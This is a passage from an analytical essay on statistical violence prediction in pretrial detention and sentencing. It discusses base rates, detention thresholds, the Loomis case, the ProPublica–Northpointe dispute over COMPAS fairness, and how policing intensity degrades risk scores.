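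Psychiatrists have had similar results when trying to predict suicide, which is also rare. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group.

With rich enough data, an extreme cutoff can still identify people at very high risk. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Police records can therefore be much more predictive than Pollanen's range suggests, at least for victims, but more than four in five of those 500 people were not shot in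 that period.

### Whether the base rates are too low

Another objection is that base rates cover only defendants whom judges released, so the rate among all defendants may be higher than 3%. Arrest figures can also undercount violent crime. Berk and colleagues note that fewer than half of murders in Philadelphia appear to lead to an arrest.

Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to his analysis, but he wrongly says that a higher true base rate would make the analysis "more conservative". A higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio a tool needs, so his figure of 32 would overstate the difficulty. Correcting a conservative assumption would strengthen his conclusion, whereas raising his base rate would weaken it.

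His numerical test is more convincing. If the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right about half the people it flagged, and current tools would still fall well short. But the change would matter, because with the COMPAS figures the positive predictive value would rise from 12% to about 21%, and a court would have to detain fewer than five people to stop one violent person.

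For a tool with a likelihood ratio of 6, the best in Pollanen's range, to be right about half the people it flags, the base rate would have to be about 14%. In Washington, D.C., the missing outcomes of detained defendants could not raise the rate that high. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) reports that 88% of defendants there go free before trial, and that police arrest 1% of those for a violent crime. Even if all of the other 12% would have been arrested for violence, the rate for all defendants would be just under 13%. The argument is weaker where judges detain more people, because more outcomes are missing.

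Pollanen also cites a study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, who found that releasing borderline defendants increased violent crime by only about half a percentage point. This is weak evidence about defendants whom almost any judge would detain.

Finally, he poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks the detained are far more dangerous than the released. If judges can already pick out the dangerous people, the tool is redundant. If the tool can't predict more accurately than judges for people whose outcomes are known, he sees no reason to trust it for the detained. But a tool can be useful without outperforming the judge if it adds information the judge lacks, as the PSA seemed to in Utah.

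Some places have much higher base rates. *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment* (Joy, 2023) found that 14% of people facing felony charges in Vermont had a new charge or arrest for a violent crime while on bail. At that rate, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 6 would be right about roughly half of the people it flagged. But the Public Safety Assessment could not accurately predict who would commit those crimes.

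### When the argument fails

The argument depends on violence being rare, so it loses its force in a group where violence is common. If 40% of a group would commit a violent crime, a tool only has to flag those people 1.5 times as often as the others (a likelihood ratio of 1.5) for half its flags to be right. Livermore and colleagues accepted that danger is easy to predict in some people, such as a man who can find sexual release only by setting fires.

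Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, combined 57 samples totalling 13,045 participants. On average, 54.8% of the people that tools classed as high-risk were violent during follow-up, which lasted about four and a half years. The rate ranged from zero to 100% across samples and tended to be higher where people not classed as high-risk were also more violent. The researchers concluded that clinicians should not attach a fixed probability to a score without knowing the local base rate.

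The share of people who commit violence also depends on how long they are followed. In the same review, the median rate of violence in high-risk groups was 12.9% a year, but the defendants in Bernalillo County spent a median of 50 days in the community. Rarity is therefore a stronger objection to pretrial detention, which is meant to prevent crimes over a few months, than to laws that commit people because of what they might do over many years. The case against the forecasts for men like Leroy Hendricks depends more on how few of the men in Padilla's study reoffended.

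Even when a court applies a risk tool only to a high-risk group, most of those flagged may be people who would not have committed violence. If officials select people because they have several convictions for violence, a tool that mainly counts such convictions will add little information, because nearly everyone in the group will score high. The tool's likelihood ratio will be lower within the group than among defendants in general, and a court that multiplied the group's odds by the general ratio would count the same convictions twice.

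Strong evidence about a particular person can overcome a low base rate. Very few people plan to rob a bank on a given morning, but hardly anyone drives around a bank with sawn-off shotguns, masks and handcuffs, as Robert Jackson's group did, unless they are planning to rob it. Evidence like that could have a likelihood ratio in the thousands. The convictions and pending charges that the Public Safety Assessment counts are weaker evidence because they are also common among people who will not hurt anyone before trial.

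## How likely a crime must be before detention is justified

In the COMPAS example, a flagged defendant had about a 12% chance of committing a violent felony before trial. Neither Congress, in the Bail Reform Act, nor the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Salerno*, specified whether that chance is high enough to justify jailing him. Anyone who justifies detention by the harm it prevents can answer this only by putting a value on the defendant's liberty and on the safety of the person he might attack.

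### The break-even risk

Let p be the chance that someone will commit the crime if released, and e the share of that risk that detention removes. H is the harm the crime would do, and D is the harm of the detention itself. On average, detention prevents p × e × H of harm, so it does more good than harm only if

p × e × H > D

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the risk that a person must exceed:

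p > D ÷ (e × H)

Suppose a judge thinks the violent felony would be 20 times as bad as jailing the defendant until trial. She also thinks jail would remove only half the risk, because he might offend in jail or after his release. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 10%, and the flagged defendant's risk is above it. If she thinks the crime would be only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 40% and she should release him.

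A defendant above the threshold should still be released if a milder measure would have a greater net benefit. For example, if 100 defendants each have a 12% risk of committing a crime, they would be expected to commit 12 crimes. Let each detention count as one unit of harm and each crime as 20. If jailing them all prevents six of the crimes, it avoids 120 units of harm and causes 100, a net benefit of 20. Ankle tags that removed 40% of the risk and did a tenth as much harm as jail would prevent 4.8 crimes, avoiding 96 units of harm and causing 10, a net benefit of 86.

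### Counting harmless detainees

Another way to set a threshold is to decide how many harmless people a court may detain for each dangerous one. If that number is k, at least one detainee in every k + 1 must be dangerous, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + k).

| Harmless detainees accepted | For this many dangerous ones | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |

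The same formula can come from weighing harms. Suppose the crime is k times as bad as the detention, detention always prevents it, and detention counts as a harm only when the detainee is harmless. Detention is then worthwhile if p × k > 1 − p, which gives p > 1 ÷ (1 + k). The break-even formula also counts the detention of people who would have committed the crime, so it gives p > 1 ÷ k.

For a crime 20 times as bad as the detention, the threshold is 4.8% if only the suffering of detainees who would not have offended counts, and 5% if every detainee's suffering counts. The choice hardly matters in that case, but for a crime exactly as bad as the detention, counting everyone's suffering raises the threshold from 50% to 100%. A judge who ignores the suffering of people who would have offended is treating them as guilty of crimes they haven't committed.

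### A month in jail or a serious assault

Economists often value a crime by asking how much people would pay to avoid it, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same injury. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), asked people to compare jail and crime directly. As Stevenson explained in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, respondents chose between pairs, such as a year in jail or a burglary. They then said how long in jail would be just as bad as the crime. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, gives the spread of their answers:

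| | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

By the median answer, jailing someone for a month prevents as much harm as it causes only if he would otherwise be certain to commit a serious assault. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson suggest that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. For detention of any length, the person's expected rate would have to be about one serious assault a month.

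Real defendants are much less dangerous than that. In one study of COMPAS, police rearrested only 2.5% of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 people from that group for a month to prevent one such offence, and by the median answer, jailing them would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention.

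Experience of jail or crime made little difference to the answers. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third said that they or a loved one had been a victim of crime. The median answers in both groups were almost the same as the median for all respondents.

### How much depends on using the median

The table shows that people disagreed widely. One in ten thought a serious assault was at least as bad as three and a half years in jail. If an assault is as bad as three and a half years in jail, a month of detention prevents as much harm as it causes when the risk is about 2.4%, just below the 2.5% for the highest-risk COMPAS group.

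To add up everyone's losses, one would normally use the mean instead of the median, and a few very long answers raise the mean a lot. The percentiles in the table imply that the mean answer for a serious assault was more than five months, so using the mean lowers the threshold for a month in jail from 100% to under 20%. Arrest figures also miss many crimes, but even if only one violent crime in four led to an arrest, the monthly risk in the highest COMPAS group would be about 10%. So for the three crimes in the survey, Stevenson and Mayson's conclusion holds up well if courts give detainees' welfare the same weight as victims'.

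They suspect that judges give it less weight, perhaps because judges assume defendants are guilty, or because so many defendants are poor and Black. They think the presumption of innocence makes this discount very hard to defend. But they concede that it can seem unjust not to favour someone the defendant has credibly threatened.

The survey's biggest gap is that it did not cover rape or murder. If people thought being killed was as bad as 40 years in jail, the threshold for a month's detention would be about a 0.2% chance of killing someone, so a court could justify jailing a person who would almost certainly kill nobody.

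The survey also leaves out the harm to neighbours, detainees' children and taxpayers. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which Stevenson and Mayson wrote with fellow law professors Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, adds that people may be bad at imagining what jail or an assault is like. In *From Damage Caps to Decarceration* (2021), Bambauer and Roth had independently used the same method to judge when prison sentences are excessive. They found women more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes. The exact medians probably shouldn't carry much weight.

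### What detention does to crime and to detainees

A survey cannot show how many crimes detention prevents. A man in jail can't rob a shop, but he may be more likely to rob one later if being in jail made him lose his job.

In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied courts that assigned cases by chance to strict and lenient judges, as the courts in Kleinberg's research did. The data covered more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Detention had no net effect on future crime.

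If that is right, e was about zero for these defendants. The threshold rises as e falls, and when e is zero no risk is high enough to justify detention, because detention prevents no crime. But the method measures the effect only on borderline defendants, whom a strict judge would jail and a lenient one would release. Jailing someone whom almost any judge would consider dangerous may well prevent crime. A zero effect on crime overall could also be a fall in violence offset by a rise in petty offences.

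Some other studies suggest that detention increases crime. *Research roundup*, by the American advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, describes one from Harris County, Texas. People detained for at least a week on misdemeanour charges faced 11% more new misdemeanour charges within a month of their bail hearings than people who had been released. In another study the risk of rearrest rose with each day in jail, but this was only a correlation, and judges may hold riskier people for longer. A review of prison research by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy similarly found that extra crime after release tended to cancel out the crime that imprisonment had prevented.

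Researchers also disagree about what happens when a whole city releases more people. The chief judge's office in Cook County, Illinois, changed its bail rules in 2017 and reported in 2019 that it had released many more defendants without a matching increase in crime. Paul Cassell and Richard Fowles reject that conclusion.

The evidence on D is less contested. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention led to more convictions and left defendants less likely to have a formal job or receive work-related benefits. Dobbie and Yang (2021) add that many of the harms can follow even a short jail stay that does not end in a conviction.

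These losses tend to fall most heavily on innocent people. American courts subtract time spent in jail before trial from a convicted defendant's sentence, but as Ferzan points out in *The Trouble with Time Served*, a defendant who is acquitted gets nothing. Gold argues in *Jail as Injunction* that courts ignore the harm to defendants when deciding whether to detain them.

### Whether needless detention is like wrongful conviction

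Andrew von Hirsch thinks courts shouldn't weigh these harms at all. In *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (von Hirsch, 1972), he imagined a state that keeps prisoners it predicts will be dangerous in pleasant quarters after their sentences end, until it considers them safe. He thought this would be unjust if the predictions were often wrong, even if it prevented more harm than it caused.

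Von Hirsch compared detaining people for crimes they would never commit to convicting the innocent. Lowering the standard of proof in criminal trials might convict many more guilty people than innocent ones, but he thought that would not justify lowering it. If a man has served his full sentence for robbery, the state may not keep him in prison for a murder he didn't commit. Von Hirsch asked why the state should be allowed to keep him there to prevent a murder he would never commit.

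Criminal courts convict some innocent people too, but von Hirsch expected predictions to produce far more mistakes. He cited a study of young offenders in California, 2.4% of whom returned to custody for a violent offence within fifteen months of release. A psychologist estimated that a scoring method could identify about half of these violent reoffenders, with eight false positives for each correct prediction. Each person identified would therefore have about an 11% risk of violent reoffending, close to the 12% in the COMPAS example. Von Hirsch's comparison is persuasive at that level of risk, but it would be much weaker if the state could show that a man was 99% likely to kill someone, because juries probably convict with less certainty than that.

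In *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, Meyerson (2009) thinks the state's duty not to lock up harmless people is stronger than its duty to protect people from criminals. She thinks a mistaken conviction wrongs the person convicted, but a mistaken acquittal wrongs nobody, not even someone the acquitted person later attacks. She thinks the same is true of mistaken detention and mistaken release. She still does not demand certainty that a person will commit a crime, since the state could then almost never act in advance.

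Meyerson criticises David Boerner's comparison of preventive detention to triage, in which a doctor tries to minimise the total harm. She argues that a doctor choosing between one patient and five has the same kind of duty to all of them, whereas a state choosing between detention and release has a duty not to harm the person it might detain and a weaker duty to protect others.

Meyerson would allow detention only if there is at least clear and convincing evidence that the person is very likely to do grave harm in the near future. She also discusses Grant Morris's stricter proposal for people with mental illness, which would require proof beyond reasonable doubt of a 90% probability of violence, suicide or serious self-injury within six months. Neither standard would allow the detention of a defendant with a 12% risk.

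Her argument explains why the threshold should be high but not exactly how high. Once she permits detention at any risk below 100%, she accepts that the state will hold some harmless people to protect others. The number she should accept surely depends partly on the crime. Under a fixed 90% rule, the police would have to release someone with an 80% chance of carrying out a massacre next week. A defender of the rule could reply that evidence strong enough to establish such a risk would usually support a charge of conspiracy or attempt.

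### The risk to possible victims

In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), usually called the Floud report, Jean Floud and Warren Young treated detention as a question of who should bear the risk. When a known offender may do grave harm again, either he risks being detained needlessly or potential victims risk being attacked. Floud and Young thought it could be fair to shift the risk to him. This is easier to defend for someone convicted of a grave crime than for a defendant awaiting trial, who may never have endangered anyone.

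The philosopher Larry Laudan and the law professor Ronald Allen think lawyers worry too much about mistakes that hurt defendants. In *Deadly Dilemmas II* (2009), they estimate that an American's lifetime chance of being wrongly convicted of a serious crime is at most 0.25%, and that the chance of being the victim of a serious crime is about 83%. The second figure is 332 times the first, and they doubt that a wrongful conviction is 332 times as bad as being the victim of a serious crime.

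This comparison does not show how much crime a particular detention would prevent. Courts can't detain people whom the police haven't caught, so many of those victims would still suffer even if courts jailed every defendant. And the risk of wrongful conviction is low partly because courts demand so much proof.

Allen and Laudan (2011) argue more convincingly in *Deadly Dilemmas III* that courts should tolerate more mistakes when the harm is still to come, because detaining a murderer beforehand would have saved his victim, while convicting him afterwards does not bring her back. Their argument seems right, although convicting a guilty man can also prevent his next crime.

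Allen and Laudan also give figures for murder, which the survey left out. People on bail or fugitives from it made up 0.12% of American adults but 13% of homicide arrests between 1990 and 2002. They estimate that refusing bail to everyone with a violent charge or a violent record would save about 1,500 lives a year. They also calculate that about one in 152 defendants bailed on violent charges later faces a murder charge for a killing during that release.

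If jailing 152 people for three months each prevented one murder, it would take 38 years of jail to save a life. Someone who thought being killed was as bad as 40 years in jail would narrowly accept that. But a one-in-152 chance of murder looks too high, since police in Washington, D.C., arrest only 1% of released defendants for any violent crime. If the true chance were a tenth as high, saving a life would take 380 years of jail.

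Allen and Laudan do not propose a threshold. They oppose unlimited use of risk in criminal law, and leave for a later discussion how to weigh the risk of crime against the risk of government abuse.

### What "clear and convincing" means as a percentage

In a survey that C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, American federal judges on average equated clear and convincing evidence with a probability of about 75%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt with about 90%. If a court had to be 75% sure that the crime itself would happen, it could detain no more than one harmless person for every three dangerous ones. If it detained people with a 12% risk of committing the crime, it would detain more than seven harmless people for each dangerous one.

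But judges usually apply the standard of proof to a claim about risk, as they did when New Jersey had to prove that R.F. was "highly likely" to reoffend. If a judge is 75% sure that a man has a 20% risk, and thinks he is harmless if that estimate is wrong, the man's overall risk is only 15%. A court that detained everyone like him would hold between five and six harmless people for each dangerous one. Under Morris's proposal, a judge who was 90% sure of a 90% risk would put the overall risk at 81% or more. A demanding standard of proof gives little protection if the risk the state must prove is low or undefined.

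### Putting a number in the statute

Von Hirsch argued that the law, not psychiatrists, should define which crimes justify confinement and how likely they must be. Stevenson and Mayson likewise argue in The Appeal that legislators should specify the probability, the kind of harm and the time period. If a statute required a 20% chance of a serious violent crime within six months, voters could see that it might mean jailing four people who would not commit such a crime for each one who would, and decide whether to accept that.

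Better evidence would narrow the disagreement further. Researchers could repeat the survey with rape and murder included. They could also study how detention affects violent crime among defendants whom most judges would jail.

Governments could also make detention less harmful by improving conditions, speeding up trials and compensating people who are later cleared. These changes would lower D, and with it the threshold, so supporters of detention have a reason to pay for them. They would not satisfy von Hirsch, because his objection already assumed that prisoners lived in pleasant quarters.

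## Whether group statistics may decide one person's case

If legislators set the threshold at 20%, a court would still have to decide whether a particular defendant was above it, and most of the evidence would be data about other people. The 36% in R.F.'s case, for example, was an estimate of the share of men in his risk group who would reoffend. Defendants object that such scores describe a group and not the person in court. They also object that the scores burden some groups, especially Black Americans, more than others.

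### From a risk group to a person

In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke used statistics to support the objection to judging individuals by group results. They examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a scoring tool that sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of the 116 offenders were violent again. Hart and his colleagues put the true rate for that category between 27% and 44%, with 95% confidence. For a single person in it, they gave a range of 3% to 91%, and they concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless". Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, set out these figures and argue that Hart and his colleagues misused them.

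Hart and his colleagues got the wider range by taking a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a sample and entering a sample size of one. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman explains the error in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015). Hart and his colleagues had imagined a player who draws one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. His chance of winning is 75%, but their method gives a range of 12% to 99%. Mossman replies that this range would suit a player who knew nothing about the deck, whereas the player in the example knows that his chance is exactly 75%. The only reason he can't be confident of winning is that 75% is well short of certainty.

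Imrey and Dawid distinguish a person's own risk, which nobody can observe, from the average risk of people with the same score. A scoring tool estimates the average. Larger samples make that estimate more precise but do not show how far each person's own risk differs from the average. A researcher would need other data, or an assumption, to give a range for R.F.'s own risk.

A judge can still use the average. Mossman imagines two sisters betting on pennies drawn from nine jars, with numbers that match the violence tool's nine categories. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister would pay up to about 17 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next penny comes from the Denver mint. She can't predict the next penny, but she would be foolish to ignore the earlier draws. Her sister would pay slightly more because she also knows that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from jar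 to jar. Neither is mistaken, because they have different information.

A judge has to decide whether to detain or release someone before she knows what he will do, so either choice could be wrong. Imrey and Dawid point out that people would consider taking precautions against a 50% chance of attempted murder next week, even though the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

The statistical reply is convincing, but it doesn't make the group figure conclusive. Unlike a sister holding a ticket, a judge can find out more before she decides. R.F. belonged both to the group of men with his score and to the group of men with cognitive limitations who had offended as juveniles, and the two groups may reoffend at very different rates. His expert was right to raise this. A group's figure can also be wrong, as the Static-99's percentages were for the men Padilla followed. Both problems are good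 reasons to distrust a particular number, and a court should let the defendant raise them.

### Generalisations in ordinary evidence

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement of individuals rests on generalisations. Jurors believe an eyewitness because they think people who saw what she saw are usually right, even though her evidence seems to be about one defendant alone. The judge who convicted Robert Jackson could infer a planned robbery from the shotguns and masks because people with innocent plans rarely carry them. A psychiatrist who interviews a prisoner in place of a scoring tool still relies on group statistics, because he compares the prisoner with earlier patients he remembers.

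Schauer was right about this, but an accurate generalisation can still be an unfair reason to confine someone. Many people think a person should answer only for what he controls. A man chose to commit his earlier robberies, but he did not choose his age, his sex or the family he grew up in. For a similar reason, Slobogin opposes detaining people solely because they are young or poor.

Leaving such factors out can make a tool overstate some people's risk. Suppose 40% of the men and 20% of the women convicted of some crime reoffend, and a tool that ignores sex puts everyone's risk at 30%. The tool overstates the women's risk by half, so a court may detain a woman partly because of what men do, which she also can't control.

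How much a person's control over a trait should matter depends on whether the state claims to be punishing them or only preventing harm. Nobody deserves a longer punishment for being young or male, but a state that is only trying to prevent harm can consistently consider anything that improves its predictions.

### What Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis raised both kinds of complaint in *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, his pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment in which he scored high-risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone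 went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

The prosecutor asked the judge to use Loomis's COMPAS scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the assessment.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy, because the company treats its formula as a trade secret. The score was about a group, although he had a right to an individual sentence. And COMPAS took account of his sex. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement by equivant, which sells COMPAS, reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously in July 2016 that judges could keep using the tool.

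On accuracy, the justices noted that Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, such as its count of twelve earlier arrests, and argue that the resulting score was wrong. This is a weak answer because he could correct a miscounted arrest but could not show that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

The justices accepted that a sentence determined by a score based on group data would raise a constitutional problem, but they thought the score could help as one piece of information among several. They quoted the state's corrections department, which had explained that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at a young age and had failed on supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the justices wanted judges to use the same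 discretion.

The justices thought that including sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women. Loomis relied on a case in which the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one, despite statistics about young men's drinking. But that case concerned equal protection, and Loomis had not made an equal protection claim. The justices also found he had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

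The *Loomis* opinion lets judges use COMPAS for three purposes:

- to divert low-risk offenders from prison
- to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community
- to set the conditions of probation and supervision

Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to impose. The score also may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

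In Wisconsin, any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the company that makes the tool keeps secret how it weighs each factor, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on the state's population. The report must add that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders high-risk, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change.

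These limits are hard to apply. If a judge decides that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that is allowed to influence the first decision will also influence the second. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If a judge can always say that, an appeal court will rarely be able to show that he broke the rules. The warnings also omit the figure a judge most needs, which is how many people with the same score go on to reoffend.

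### ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters compared defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. The company, then called Northpointe, published a reply that July. Both relied on much the same data:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
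|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, by the official record | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated white defendants low-risk much more often than Black defendants.

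Northpointe emphasised the last row, which gives the positive predictive value (PPV). A higher rating was right about equally often for both races, so a judge had no reason to read it differently for a Black defendant. If anything, a higher rating was wrong slightly more often for white defendants (41%) than for Black defendants (37%).

Both sides had their figures right. They disagreed about which figures a fair tool should equalise.

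### Why the figures cannot all be equal

In an invented example, a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups. 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would reoffend. The tool has the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, and would not | 20 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
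| PPV | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The developers could change the tool to flag 40% of the harmless people in group B, as it does in group A. It would then flag 32 harmless people in group B along with the 12 who would reoffend, and its PPV for that group would fall to 27%.

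If a tool has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in two groups, a flag multiplies everyone's odds of being dangerous by the same likelihood ratio. If group A starts at odds of 1 to 1 and group B at 1 to 4, flagged members of the two groups end at different odds, so the tool's positive predictive value differs between the groups. No adjustment can avoid this. The only useful exceptions are groups with equal base rates and a tool that never flags a harmless person.

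Alexandra Chouldechova proved this conflict for risk tools in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that give each person a probability. The proofs also apply to judges. If the groups reoffended at different rates, a judge who was equally accurate about both by the measure in the last row of ProPublica's table would have unequal error rates.

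ProPublica's error rates do not show that COMPAS was badly built. But Northpointe's reply does not change the fact that harmless Black defendants were much more likely than harmless white defendants to be rated high risk. A court that uses the rating to jail people is therefore more likely to jail a harmless defendant by mistake if that defendant is Black. This disparity matters less if the rating only leads to offers of help.

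The reason the base rates differ also matters. ProPublica counted new charges rather than crimes, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the view, held by many researchers, that making a tool treat groups more equally will make it less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. They argue that this harm is largely an illusion, mainly because accuracy studies check predictions against arrests. Black and white Americans use marijuana illegally at similar rates, for example, but police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often. A tool could therefore become worse at predicting such arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime.

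That argument is sound for drug possession. The experiments in the article support it much less than the authors suggest.

They first estimate that COMPAS gives Black defendants scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix don't include the number of earlier arrests or convictions, which COMPAS relies on heavily. Differences in criminal records could therefore explain some or all of the gap.

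Because the COMPAS formula is secret, they then train their own model and adjust it until it rates nearly the same share of Black defendants and other defendants low-risk. The article defines a "positive" result in two opposite ways, but its counts make sense only if "positive" means a low-risk rating. On that reading, the adjusted model equalizes the groups' rates by rating about 98% of both low-risk. It flags only 20 of the 441 people who were rearrested within two years, whereas the unadjusted model flagged 210.

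A second version, which aims for equal error rates, is more useful. It cuts the share of Black defendants wrongly flagged from 27% to 8%, and the share of others from 10% to 3%. But it fails to flag 261 of the 441 people who were rearrested, up from 151, and Black defendants are still nearly three times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Much of the improvement seems to come from flagging fewer people, which a court could also do by raising the cutoff.

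The experiments never measure actual crime, so they can't show that the added mistakes cancel out the bias in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that an adjustment could correct too much or too little. Their article gives courts a good reason to stop counting drug arrests when judging whether someone is dangerous, but it doesn't show that equal treatment has no drawbacks when the predicted outcome is serious violence.

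### What heavier policing does to a prediction

Biased policing can distort both the facts that go into a score and the outcome used to test it. If police watch a neighbourhood closely, harmless residents collect more arrests and pending charges. A tool that counts these is then less able to distinguish harmless people from violent ones. Pollanen calls this effect the "surveillance ceiling".

He illustrates this with two groups in which 3% of people would commit a violent offence. The tool looks for ten risk markers and flags anyone who has enough of them. In both groups, 68% of violent people have any given marker. Among harmless people, 15% have it in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one.

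| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |
| People detained per violent offence prevented | 1.6 | 9.1 |

An arrest is weaker evidence of danger where police arrest many harmless people. In the lightly policed group, violent people are about 4.5 times as likely as harmless people to have been arrested (68 ÷ 15). In the heavily policed group, they are only 1.9 times as likely (68 ÷ 35), and no choice of cutoff can restore the lost information.

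The result depends on the assumptions that the groups are equally violent, that the tool simply counts markers, and that heavier policing adds markers to harmless people but not to violent ones. Pollanen relaxes the last assumption by giving violent people in the heavily policed group each marker 75% of the time. The gap between the two PPVs then shrinks from about sixfold to about fivefold.

He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. A likelihood ratio of 57 is more than nine times the best he reports for current tools, so the gap between real groups is probably much smaller.

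Pollanen also checks the idea against COMPAS data from Broward County. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average (3.54 against 1.96). Among defendants who were not rearrested for violence, Black defendants were 2.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as high risk for violence (14.2% against 4.9%). These results fit the surveillance ceiling, but they would also fit a real difference in rates of violence, for the reason Chouldechova proved. Pollanen accepts that the data do not show what caused the gap.

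A developer could give an arrest less weight for people from heavily policed groups. But that might require the tool to use race, which American lawyers often assume is illegal. The law professor Deborah Hellman, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argues that a developer can probably use race lawfully to decide which other facts a tool should count.

### Starr, Harcourt and the biases of judges

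The law professor Sonja Starr objects to using such tools in sentencing at all. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she argues that many of them lead courts to punish people for being male or poor, because these tools count sex, unemployment or lack of education. The *Loomis* opinion quotes her point that a tool that includes sex will always score a man higher than "otherwise-identical women". She thinks this is unconstitutional even if the averages are accurate. She adds that the tools predict whether someone will reoffend, not whether prison would make that less likely.

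In *Against Prediction* (2007), Bernard Harcourt objects to profiling partly because of how people respond to it. If police concentrate on one group, its members may commit fewer crimes, but everyone else has less to fear and may commit more. Total crime rises if people outside the group respond more strongly to this change in policing than its members do.

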